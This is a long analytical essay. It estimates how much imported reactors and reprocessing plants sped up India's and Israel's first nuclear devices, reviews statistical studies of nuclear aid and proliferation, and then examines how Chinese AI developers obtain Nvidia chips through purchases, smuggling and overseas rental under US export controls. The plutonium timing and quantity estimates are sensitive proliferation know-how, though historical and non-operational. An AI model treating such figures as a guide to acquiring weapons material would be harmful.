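CIRUS took 7½ years to go from the signed agreement to full power, and Dhruva took about 13 years from the start of work to normal running. On that comparison, a home-built reactor would have delayed India's plutonium by about 5½ years and the test by only one year, to 1975. The first Khushab reactor suggests a longer delay. It took 9 to 13 years to start up, against 4¼ for CIRUS, which would have made the plutonium 5 to 9 years late and the test between six months and 4½ years late. If India had built as quickly as North Korea did at Yongbyon, or had bought a reactor from another supplier within a couple of years, the test could still have taken place on the same date.

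None of these reactors is perfectly comparable to the one India would have built in the 1950s, when it had only the 1 MW Apsara to learn from. India could easily have taken longer to build that reactor than it later took to build Dhruva, although Dhruva was the larger project.

Reprocessing, rather than the reactor, limited India's supply of plutonium in the 1960s. Even if CIRUS had reached full power three years later than it did and run at 40 per cent of capacity, its fuel would have contained some 16 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1969, and the reprocessing plant had recovered only about 6. A late reactor might still have delayed those 6 kilograms, because the plant's staff seem to have discovered most of its faults by running radioactive fuel through it, which they could not have done without a reactor. It is therefore safer to assume that the separated plutonium would have been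 almost as late as the reactor.

The estimate of slack is uncertain because it depends on how much plutonium the designers needed. If they had wanted 8 kilograms in hand instead of 6, India would have reached that amount around the middle of 1970, and the slack would be about four years. The Purnima research reactor, which held about 19 kilograms, could make a bigger difference. If the designers could not have finished the device without it, the program needed 19 kilograms, and by a rough estimate of India's stock it had that much only around the end of 1972. The slack would then be at most a year and a half, and plutonium that came 5½ years late would have delayed the test by at least four years. It isn't clear how much the designers relied on Purnima, but other countries made first devices without such a reactor, so the longer slack is more likely.

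### Israel's lack of slack

Israel separated its first plutonium in late 1965 or 1966 and assembled two or three devices around the end of May 1967. If Dimona ran well at 39 MW from the start of 1965, its fuel contained 6 kilograms by about August of that year, and the plant could have recovered them in the first half of 1966. That would leave about a year of slack. If the American visitors of April 1966 were right that the reactor had made at most about 3 kilograms by then, it reached 6 only around August 1966. After time for cooling and separation, the slack would be a few months or none. (Anyone who prefers Hersh's date of early 1968, when Israel supposedly ordered regular production, can add most of another year.)

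France supplied Israel with both the reactor and the separation plant, so the comparison should cover the time from the start of work to the first separated plutonium. Israel took eight to nine years from the main agreement. Pakistan took 13 to 15 years at Khushab, four to seven years longer, and it had foreign help with reprocessing. If Israel's schedule could have absorbed at most a year of that delay, its first device would have come three to seven years later than it did, between 1970 and 1974.

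The separation plant may have saved Israel as much time as the reactor did. India needed about five years after its plant opened to recover enough plutonium for one device, while Israel needed a year or two. If Israel had bought only the reactor and then taken as long as India to recover the plutonium, that alone would have delayed its first bomb by three or four years.

The reactor's larger size also saved time. Bergmann requested a 10 MW reactor from the United States in 1956. At 270 full-power days a year, it would have made about 2.6 kilograms of plutonium annually, and Israel would have waited 4½ years for the 12 kilograms that two devices need. A 40 MW reactor makes 12 kilograms in about 14 months.

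The French reactor and plant seem to have saved Israel three to seven years, though both ends of that range are uncertain. North Korea's experience would suggest they saved almost no time, since it went from starting work at Yongbyon to reprocessing in about seven to nine years, as quickly as Israel did with French engineers on the site. But North Korea had decades of Soviet training and a simple design to copy. Israel had neither in 1957, and its own scientists were divided over whether to try.

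France may also have shortened the work on the device. According to Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), France gave Israel a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French tests. If so, without French help, both the plutonium and the design would have taken Israel longer, and a late design could have delayed the device even after the plutonium was ready.

A delay of several years would also have given other governments more time to stop the project. De Gaulle tried in 1960, and Kennedy pressed for inspections in 1963. An Israel five years behind would still have had no bomb when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 or when Nixon and Meir reached their understanding in 1969. If, as an illustration, each extra year had carried a one-in-ten chance of ending the program, a five-year delay would have had a 41 per cent chance of ending it. This makes it hard to separate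 a delay from a cancellation.

Even if slack in the schedule keeps a late reactor from delaying the first device, the owner still has less plutonium on every later date. At CIRUS, losing 5½ years of operation at 40 per cent of capacity would have meant about 29 kilograms less plutonium, nearly enough for five devices. At Dimona, losing five years would have meant about 50 kilograms less, enough for eight.

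### When having plutonium changes the decision

The main objection to the Indian estimate is that it assumes the decision to build a bomb did not depend on having the plutonium. Governments may decide to build a bomb partly because they already can. The physicist John Holdren wrote in 1983 that civilian nuclear programs might be "an irresistible temptation" to a government that was not provoked enough to start from scratch. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) quotes this passage, then argues against it. If Holdren's point applies to India, later plutonium would have delayed the decision, and the slack would have come later too.

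The model can include a number *k*, the share of the plutonium's delay that carries over to the design and the decision. If *k* is zero, a delay in the plutonium has no effect on either, and if *k* is one, each year's delay in the plutonium delays both by a year.

*delay to the first device = the larger of D − S and k × D*

For India, with 4½ years of slack, the test moves by the following number of years.

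| Plutonium late by (D) | *k* = 0 | *k* = ½ | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5½ years | 1 | 2¾ | 5½ |
| 9 years | 4½ | 4½ | 9 |

Some evidence suggests that *k* was fairly high. Shastri announced work on peaceful explosives in November 1964, three months after the Trombay plant began treating fuel. Bhabha had just told the country that it could have a bomb in eighteen months, which nobody would have believed if India had had no large reactor. India had also already paid most of the capital cost, so its government had to weigh the benefits of a bomb against only the small amount still to be spent.

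The rest of the Indian record suggests that the imports saved less time. Sarabhai stopped the design work in 1966 while plutonium was accumulating nearby. By the war of late 1971, India had had enough plutonium for a device for about two years. On Perkovich's reading, Gandhi's government accepted the idea of building one after that war. China's test and the war with Pakistan did more to start the two rounds of work than any event at Trombay, and both would have happened on the same dates without CIRUS. Taiwan also had a full store of used fuel for years but never reprocessed much of it.

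A *k* of about a half, or somewhat less, fits this mixed record, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. With that value, CIRUS brought forward India's plutonium by about five or six years and its test by about one to three. The objection does not change the answer for Israel, because Ben-Gurion had wanted the option of a bomb since 1955, before there was any reactor that could have prompted the idea, and a program with no slack would have been delayed by the full D years without the import, whatever the value of *k*.

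### Foreign aid and the chance of getting the bomb

Two cases are too few to show how much foreign help matters in general, so political scientists have looked for a pattern across all countries. They usually record, for each country and year, whether the country had received help, other facts about it, and whether it then got nuclear weapons.

Kroenig compared countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance with countries that didn't, using 5,901 country-years from 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. He defined sensitive assistance as help with designing or building a weapon, a significant amount of weapon-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Three of the twelve countries that received it (Israel, China and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000, compared with six of the roughly 140 that received none.

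He then estimated how sensitive assistance affected the hazard, the chance that a country without nuclear weapons acquires them in a given year. After he allowed for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government, assistance raised the hazard by 711 per cent, to about eight times its level without help. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programs, the increase was 338 per cent, to a little over four times. The smaller figure is more useful here because all the countries in that comparison were trying to build nuclear weapons.

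A higher hazard should mean a shorter wait. In a made-up example, a program with a 4 per cent chance of success each year has an even chance of finishing within 17 years. If help makes the yearly chance 4.4 times as high, the program has an even chance of finishing in less than four. But one can't read Kroenig's result as thirteen years saved. The real chance changes as a program matures, and his study doesn't distinguish help that speeds a program up from help that lets it succeed at all. The same hazard ratio would appear if help rescued a few programs that would otherwise have failed, without speeding up any that would have succeeded anyway.

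It also leaves out reactors. Israel counts as a recipient because of the Saint-Gobain plant and the weapon design, but India does not, although it had CIRUS. If Vitro's design for the Trombay plant qualified as help with reprocessing, India would be a fourth aided success and the result would probably be stronger. In a footnote, Kroenig reports testing the effect of ever having received foreign help to build a research or power reactor. The effect was negative in every version of the model and statistically significant in some. He suggests that countries may have given up the bomb in return for civilian technology, which is the central bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

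Any study of this kind has to deal with selection bias, because suppliers do not give nuclear aid at random. Governments that want a bomb look harder for help, so they would get more bombs than other governments even if the help were useless. Israel, for example, wanted a weapons option before it looked for a supplier. The fall from 711 to 338 per cent when the comparison covers only countries with weapons programs suggests that motive explains part of the link.

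Kroenig responded by matching each aided case with the most similar unaided one. Across 280 matched observations from 48 countries, the estimated effect rose to around 1,200 per cent. This makes it less likely that differences in wealth or rivalries, which he could measure, explain the result, but he did not match on how much a government wanted the bomb. The result also depends on a small number of cases. It remains statistically significant if any one of Israel, China and Pakistan is removed, but not if any two are.

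Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied a much wider range of aid, using more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. He found that states that received more of this aid were more likely to start weapons programs and to get the bomb, especially when they faced a security threat. His evidence suggests that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor, as in the CIRUS deal, raises the risk. Kroenig was one of four critics who responded in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Correspondence*.

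The two studies disagree about reactors partly because they count different things. Miller notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. A long list of agreements may therefore reflect an ambitious government or a busy atomic energy commission more than any equipment the country received. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, argues that such research has also overshadowed nuclear supply's role in preventing the spread of weapons.

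Fuhrmann found that civilian nuclear aid is linked to later decisions to start a weapons program, which is the best statistical support for a *k* above zero. Selection bias weakens this evidence, because a leader like Nehru, who wanted to keep the option of a bomb open, would sign more aid agreements. The finding also does not show how long a program takes once it has begun.

### Help that fails, and help that slows

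Other researchers doubt that foreign help does much good. Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, called his 2013 chapter on the subject "Stop Helping Me". He argues more broadly, in the Wilson Center's research summary *Alexander H. Montgomery*, that nuclear ideas and equipment are hard to move from one setting to another. He notes that every later country took longer than the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that started from nothing. Kroenig describes an earlier version of this argument, which holds that buyers still struggle because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire only by doing the work.

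In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans timed 17 dedicated weapons projects from the decision to pursue a bomb to the first successful test, or to usable weapons if there was no test. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. If access to equipment mattered most, the later projects should have been faster, because technology had spread and black markets had grown.

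Hymans attributes this to management: the work went well where politicians left scientists and engineers alone, and stalled where a ruler interfered. He thinks a well-run project can use foreign help to move much faster, while a badly run one wastes it or even suffers from it. Libya bought a complete kit for a centrifuge plant in 1997, and much of it was still in the packing crates when inspectors came to collect it after 2003. Argentina's president, Juan Perón, lost the support of his country's own scientists by backing an Austrian physicist who wrongly announced in the early 1950s that he had achieved controlled fusion. Yugoslavia sent young researchers to the best Western laboratories, and thousands of its scientists and engineers decided to stay abroad.

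On Hymans's account, India and Israel were among the countries best placed to benefit from an imported reactor. He credits India with a strong civil service that let its scientists lead. Libya's imported equipment, by contrast, saved it no time. If Hymans is right, estimates of the years saved that are based on India and Israel are too high for an average buyer.

If weak countries are the ones that ask for aid, aided programs will look slow even when the aid speeds them up. This selection bias, which works in the opposite direction from the one described earlier, would make aid look harmful in a crude comparison of the early projects. By Hymans's count, the United States took three years, the Soviet Union four, and Britain and France six each. China, with Soviet plants and training, took nine, and India, with CIRUS, took ten. China and India were much poorer and had less industry than the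 other four, which is why they needed help.

Some of the slowdown after 1970 may also reflect which countries were still trying. By then many countries with good laboratories and competent ministries either had the bomb or had decided to do without it, so later attempts came disproportionately from governments that were bad at running large projects. Hymans would accept much of this, since he blames weak institutions for the slowdown, but it weakens the case that nuclear projects in general became harder.

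He argues that previous nuclear experience explains little, and says that India was the only one of the 17 with ready access to separated plutonium or enriched uranium when its project began, yet still needed ten years. But India had almost no separated plutonium in 1964, and needed about half of those ten years to get enough for one device. It is therefore a better example of a program that lacked material than of one that wasted it.

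Counting from the decision also leaves out time that an import saved beforehand. Canada agreed to supply CIRUS eight years before Shastri approved work on an explosive. If India had only started building a reactor in 1964, and had taken as long as it did with Dhruva, the reactor would have been running normally in about 1977, three years after India actually tested. The ten-year figure includes none of that saving. Even so, Hymans's study measures timing more directly than the others.

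### Power stations and outside pressure

Miller asked a narrower question, whether building nuclear power stations leads to bombs. He left out research reactors, so he did not count CIRUS or Dimona. Using data from 1954 to 2000, he compared how likely countries with and without power reactors were to start a weapons program in a given year.

| | Chance of starting a weapons program in a given year |
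|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17 per cent |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25 per cent |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51 per cent |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20 per cent |

Countries that build power stations are richer and more industrial. Once Miller allowed for this, the difference in the bottom half of the table, which seems to support the usual fear, shrank to 40 per cent higher odds and was not statistically significant. A country's industrial capacity mattered about five times as much. Multiplied by the number of country-years, the table's percentages come to one start against fourteen in the top half and four against eleven in the bottom half. Miller acknowledges that so few events can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

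He also looked at the 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons from 1954 on. Four of the nine with nuclear power programs succeeded, as did three of the eight without. This comparison covers whether countries succeeded, not how quickly, and 17 cases are too few to show much more than that there was no dramatic difference.

Miller comes closest to addressing timing when he explains why the effect is so weak. Power programs bring in foreign firms and inspectors and make countries dependent on imports, so other governments notice more of what those countries do and have more to threaten them with. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated 51.5 per cent of weapons programs in countries without power reactors and 14.8 per cent in countries where reactors were running or under construction. They were more likely to overestimate programs in the second group.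 India and Israel fit this pattern well, since the Americans overestimated India's plutonium and missed Israel's separation plant.

The United States also imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which a country with a nuclear power program was pursuing weapons, compared with 8.9 per cent for countries without one. Miller thinks such sanctions may lengthen a weapons program even when they don't end it, which gives time for a new leader to take power or for the country's security to improve. He doesn't estimate how many years they add.

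*Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a formal model in which aid shortens the time to a bomb but also lets the donor learn how competent the recipient is. The donor can use that knowledge to decide what to offer in return for restraint. Canada learned a good deal about Indian competence at CIRUS, but by then it had little left to offer that India needed.

Taiwan and Sweden still needed American nuclear supplies. Most of the Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said they had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had planned from the late 1940s to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of generating power. By the early 1960s, however, its power reactors depended on American heavy water, and military use would have gone against the spirit of its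 agreement with Washington. Cheap American enriched fuel then drew Sweden towards a type of reactor less suited to weapons, and it gave up the idea of a bomb.

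## China's AI developers and the chips they import

Chinese companies train most of their leading AI models on chips that the American company Nvidia designs and TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. The United States has restricted sales of the best of these chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers still get access to Nvidia chips by buying the ones that Washington allows, smuggling others, and renting computing power in data centres abroad.

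### What an AI chip does

An AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train the model, a developer repeatedly runs text through it, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers. An AI chip has thousands of small circuits that do these calculations at the same time, far more than an ordinary processor has.

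Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on one calculation. They have to exchange results constantly, so slow links between chips leave many of them idle. Running a finished model depends more on memory. To produce each word, a chip has to read a large part of the model's parameters, and it often spends longer waiting for them than calculating. AI chips therefore carry stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside the processor. A chip that is poor for training can still run models well if it has plenty of HBM.

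Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the method, which divides a chip's maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. By Nvidia's published figures, an H200 counts as 1, because it is an H100 with more and faster memory. A B200, from the later Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.3, and an H20, which Nvidia designed for China, counts as 0.15. The measure ignores memory and the links between chips, so it understates how useful the H20 is for running models.

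Before the controls, Nvidia had 90 per cent of China's AI compute market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Its lead was partly in software, since most AI developers, including Chinese ones, had written their programs for Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies could also design AI chips, but the best factories for making them were in Taiwan.

### American rules from 2022 to 2026

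The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of these chips. Its first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that calculated quickly and had fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower links, and sold it in China without a licence. A year later BIS stopped considering link speed, which ended those sales. It also blacklisted 13 Chinese entities developing advanced chips, so that any factory would need a licence to make chips for them (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*).

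The 2023 rule applied to Chinese-owned companies wherever they were located. That became less certain in May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied.

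Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was slow enough to escape the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the administration required licences for it too, then reversed itself in July. In August it agreed to issue licences if Nvidia gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue. By then, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

The H200 was a much larger concession, since it calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow it to go to China for civil use, and approved limited exports on 13 January 2026, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published two days later, set out how officials would judge each application. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory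 had to check every shipment before it left the United States, and BIS wanted a list of any remote users in China and seven other countries.

The H200 was far from obsolete, though it was no longer Nvidia's best chip. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips of the H200's generation. It also noted that developers had used earlier generations to train leading models for roughly four years. On that pattern, the H200, released in March 2024, would be useful until about 2028.

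Renting computing power remained legal throughout. BIS had issued an opinion in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries to which nobody could ship the chips.

BIS mostly closed this gap on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the new rule and wrote it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes its main provisions:

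- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a legal measure of calculating speed. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
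- Data centres that already supply this much to such companies have 90 days to get a licence, which means until 17 February 2027.
- Advanced chips now also need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user is a qualifying American company.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s or 330 B200s, which is very little for training. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites to run models, but it couldn't combine them to train a large one.

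Congress may go further. Three bills were due to be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. None of the three was law on 4 December, and Nvidia successfully lobbied in 2025 to remove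 a similar measure from the defence bill.

| Route | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buying Blackwell chips | Barred in practice; Congress may write an 18-month ban into law |
| Buying H200s | BIS considers licences case by case, but Nvidia has stopped shipping and Beijing limits imports |
| Renting abroad above 12 million TPP | New chips need a licence; existing services have until 17 February 2027 |
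| Renting abroad below 12 million TPP | Outside the new requirement |
| Buying chipmaking machines | Restricted since 2022; the MATCH Act would add to the limits |

### Legal purchases

The H20 was the main legal import in 2024. The *Financial Times* reported that July that analysts expected Nvidia to deliver about a million of them to China over the year. A million H20s have only about the calculating speed of 150,000 H100s.

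Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly wanted 400,000 H200s between them after Trump's announcement. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the United States had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible. Deliveries rose in the autumn. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In November, Nvidia announced without explanation that it was no longer shipping them.

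Beijing was at least as much of an obstacle as Washington. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had presumably already cleared the American controls. But the number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at the same assumed price the chips would be worth at least $15 billion, six times the quarter's sales. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the reported number is too high.

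### Smuggling

The most careful estimate of chip smuggling is in *Diversion and resale* (Juniewicz 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. Juniewicz started with indictments and press investigations, which document missing or diverted chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, her median estimate is higher, at 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

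She puts the documented cases at about a quarter of all the compute that China bought legally or made itself. This implies roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources, and about 1.9 million in total with the median estimate for smuggling. Smuggled chips were therefore around 35 per cent of the total, with a range of 19 to 57 per cent based on her low and high estimates.

Trade records provide a partial check on the median estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, and each H100-equivalent cost $40,000 including its share of the server, it would account for 80,000 H100-equivalents. That is about an eighth of the median estimate from one country, which is consistent with the estimate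 but doesn't prove it.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. A few days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips.

### Renting abroad

Chinese developers can rent chips that they could not import. In an early case, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report recounted by Asia Times. Larger companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, later moved training of their newest language models to Singapore, Malaysia and other countries after Washington tightened the rules in April 2025, according to people who spoke to the *Financial Times*, as TechSpot reported.

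ByteDance made the largest deal for which details are public. It arranged to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani, a local cloud company that had previously run only about $100 million of hardware. The new cluster was worth more than $2.5 billion. Nvidia had no objection and said the deal complied with the export rules then in force, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. The cluster has the computing power of about 82,000 H100s, more than a hundred times the limit that BIS set in November.

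Nobody knows how much US compute Chinese companies rent in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents were sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, and that about 9 million of those were available for anyone to rent. The 9 million is a ceiling, since Chinese companies did not rent them all. The ByteDance deal alone sets a floor of 82,000 for 2026. The true figure could be almost anywhere in between, so it is unclear whether renting matters more than smuggling.

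### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 with a technical report that gives unusual detail about the hardware. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 US export rules.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which is a word or part of a word. The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard approximation gives the amount of arithmetic:

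*operations = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens*

Training V3 took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 trillion trillion. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this run, which is 54 days on 2,048 chips. Each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, 17 per cent of its rated maximum in 8-bit arithmetic. Low percentages are normal because chips wait for data and for each other, and some steps need more precise arithmetic.

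By the same calculation, the run would have taken about a year on the same number of H20s, each working at 17 per cent of its much lower maximum. The H20's fast memory and links would probably have let it work at a higher percentage, so six months might be closer. DeepSeek could also have used more chips or trained a smaller model.

DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.6 million, a figure that became famous. It is the cost of renting chips at $2 an hour for all 2.788 million chip-hours of training, and DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Buying 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million.

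DeepSeek probably bought its Nvidia H800 chips legally, though it doesn't explain in its report how it got them. Nvidia could sell H800s in China until October 2023, and in 2025 it told reporters that DeepSeek had acquired them lawfully. DeepSeek also had a head start because its parent, a hedge fund called High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 older Nvidia A100s before any of the American chip controls existed.

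The H800's weakness was its slow links to other chips, and much of DeepSeek's engineering went into working around them. V3 contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Because the experts are spread across different machines, this creates a lot of traffic between machines. The engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip for moving data, and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate and communicate at the same time. Doing much of the arithmetic in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers roughly doubled the chips' maximum arithmetic speed and reduced the memory needed.

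These methods let DeepSeek get more out of its chips, but it still needed them. The H800 was as fast at arithmetic as any chip American developers could buy in quantity in 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In late 2025 *The Information* reported that DeepSeek was training on thousands of Blackwell chips that smugglers had taken out of data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Nvidia said at the time that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling. If the report is right, DeepSeek thought foreign chips were worth the legal risk even with its more efficient methods.

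### Huawei's chips

The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. The Ascend 910C joins two of the company's earlier processors in one package. Its rated speed is about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, around 79 per cent of the H100's and a third of the B200's.

Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them and is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that CloudMatrix used around four times as much electricity as the Nvidia system, or more than twice as much for each calculation. China has plenty of electricity, so this is less of a handicap there than in a country with little to spare.

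Huawei's output is a bigger problem. Epoch AI cites a reported target of 400,000 Ascend chips for 2025, including the weaker 910B. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. If all the chips had been 910Cs, Kessler's maximum would equal about 158,000 H100s and the target about 316,000. Both are well below Juniewicz's median for smuggled chips, although hers covers several years. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026.

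Epoch AI adds that Huawei's chips are spread among many developers and have a high defect rate. Defects matter more in training than in most uses, because one failed chip can stop the whole cluster. If each chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, a cluster the size of DeepSeek's would stop about once every five days. If the chips were ten times as likely to fail, it would stop about twice a day.

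Huawei has shown that its chips can train a large model. In May 2025 its researchers described training a model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The model had 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek's V3. But Huawei's researchers could get help from the company's own hardware engineers. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips and had repeated failures, even with Huawei engineers on hand. According to the report, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Huawei chips for running the model.

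Two inputs limit how many chips Huawei can make. The first is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had already stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of its 910C chips at eight stacks each. As Huawei uses them up, it will depend on CXMT, a Chinese memory company that is still learning to make HBM.

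Chipmaking equipment is the other constraint, and it is China's most valuable import in this field because it lets China make its own chips. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, uses older ASML machines and repeats the printing steps. This works, but it takes longer and ruins more chips.

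China has bought as much of the permitted equipment as it can. It spent $49.6 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024, more than any other country, according to the industry association SEMI, although most of these machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The machines need regular servicing and spare parts, which is why the servicing clause in the MATCH Act was so contentious. Its sponsors softened it from a ban to a requirement for American permission.

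Even Huawei's own chips have been partly imported. The Taiwanese company TSMC made more than two million Ascend processor dies for a customer that turned out to be passing them to Huawei, according to a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Some of the apparent growth in Chinese production therefore came from dies made in Taiwan. TSMC stopped the shipments in 2024.

### Effects on China's lag

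Chinese developers expect to release models more slowly without imports, and this is the most direct evidence that imports kept them close to the leaders. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, normally releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, 2026). Its next model, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027.

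People inside one company made this forecast a week after the rule took effect, before the 90 days for existing services had run out. Moonshot could also choose to keep to its schedule by training smaller models. But the company has little reason to tell customers and investors about such a weakness, so the forecast is probably sincere.

Other delays have more than one cause. Z.AI, another Beijing developer, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed new safeguards by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The delay began before the remote-access rule existed, so the rule can't explain most of it, though it could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes the two restrictions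 as arriving together. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors because of export controls, distillation limits and the state of Chinese chips.

A rough calculation from China's stock of chips gives a similar number of months. Without smuggling, China would have had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of 1.9 million. If its stock was doubling every year, it would have reached 1.9 million seven or eight months later. The delay in models would be shorter than this delay in compute if developers used their chips more efficiently. They evidently can, since they have stayed within months of the American leaders with about a tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. On 23 November, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let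 it match models three or four times its size.

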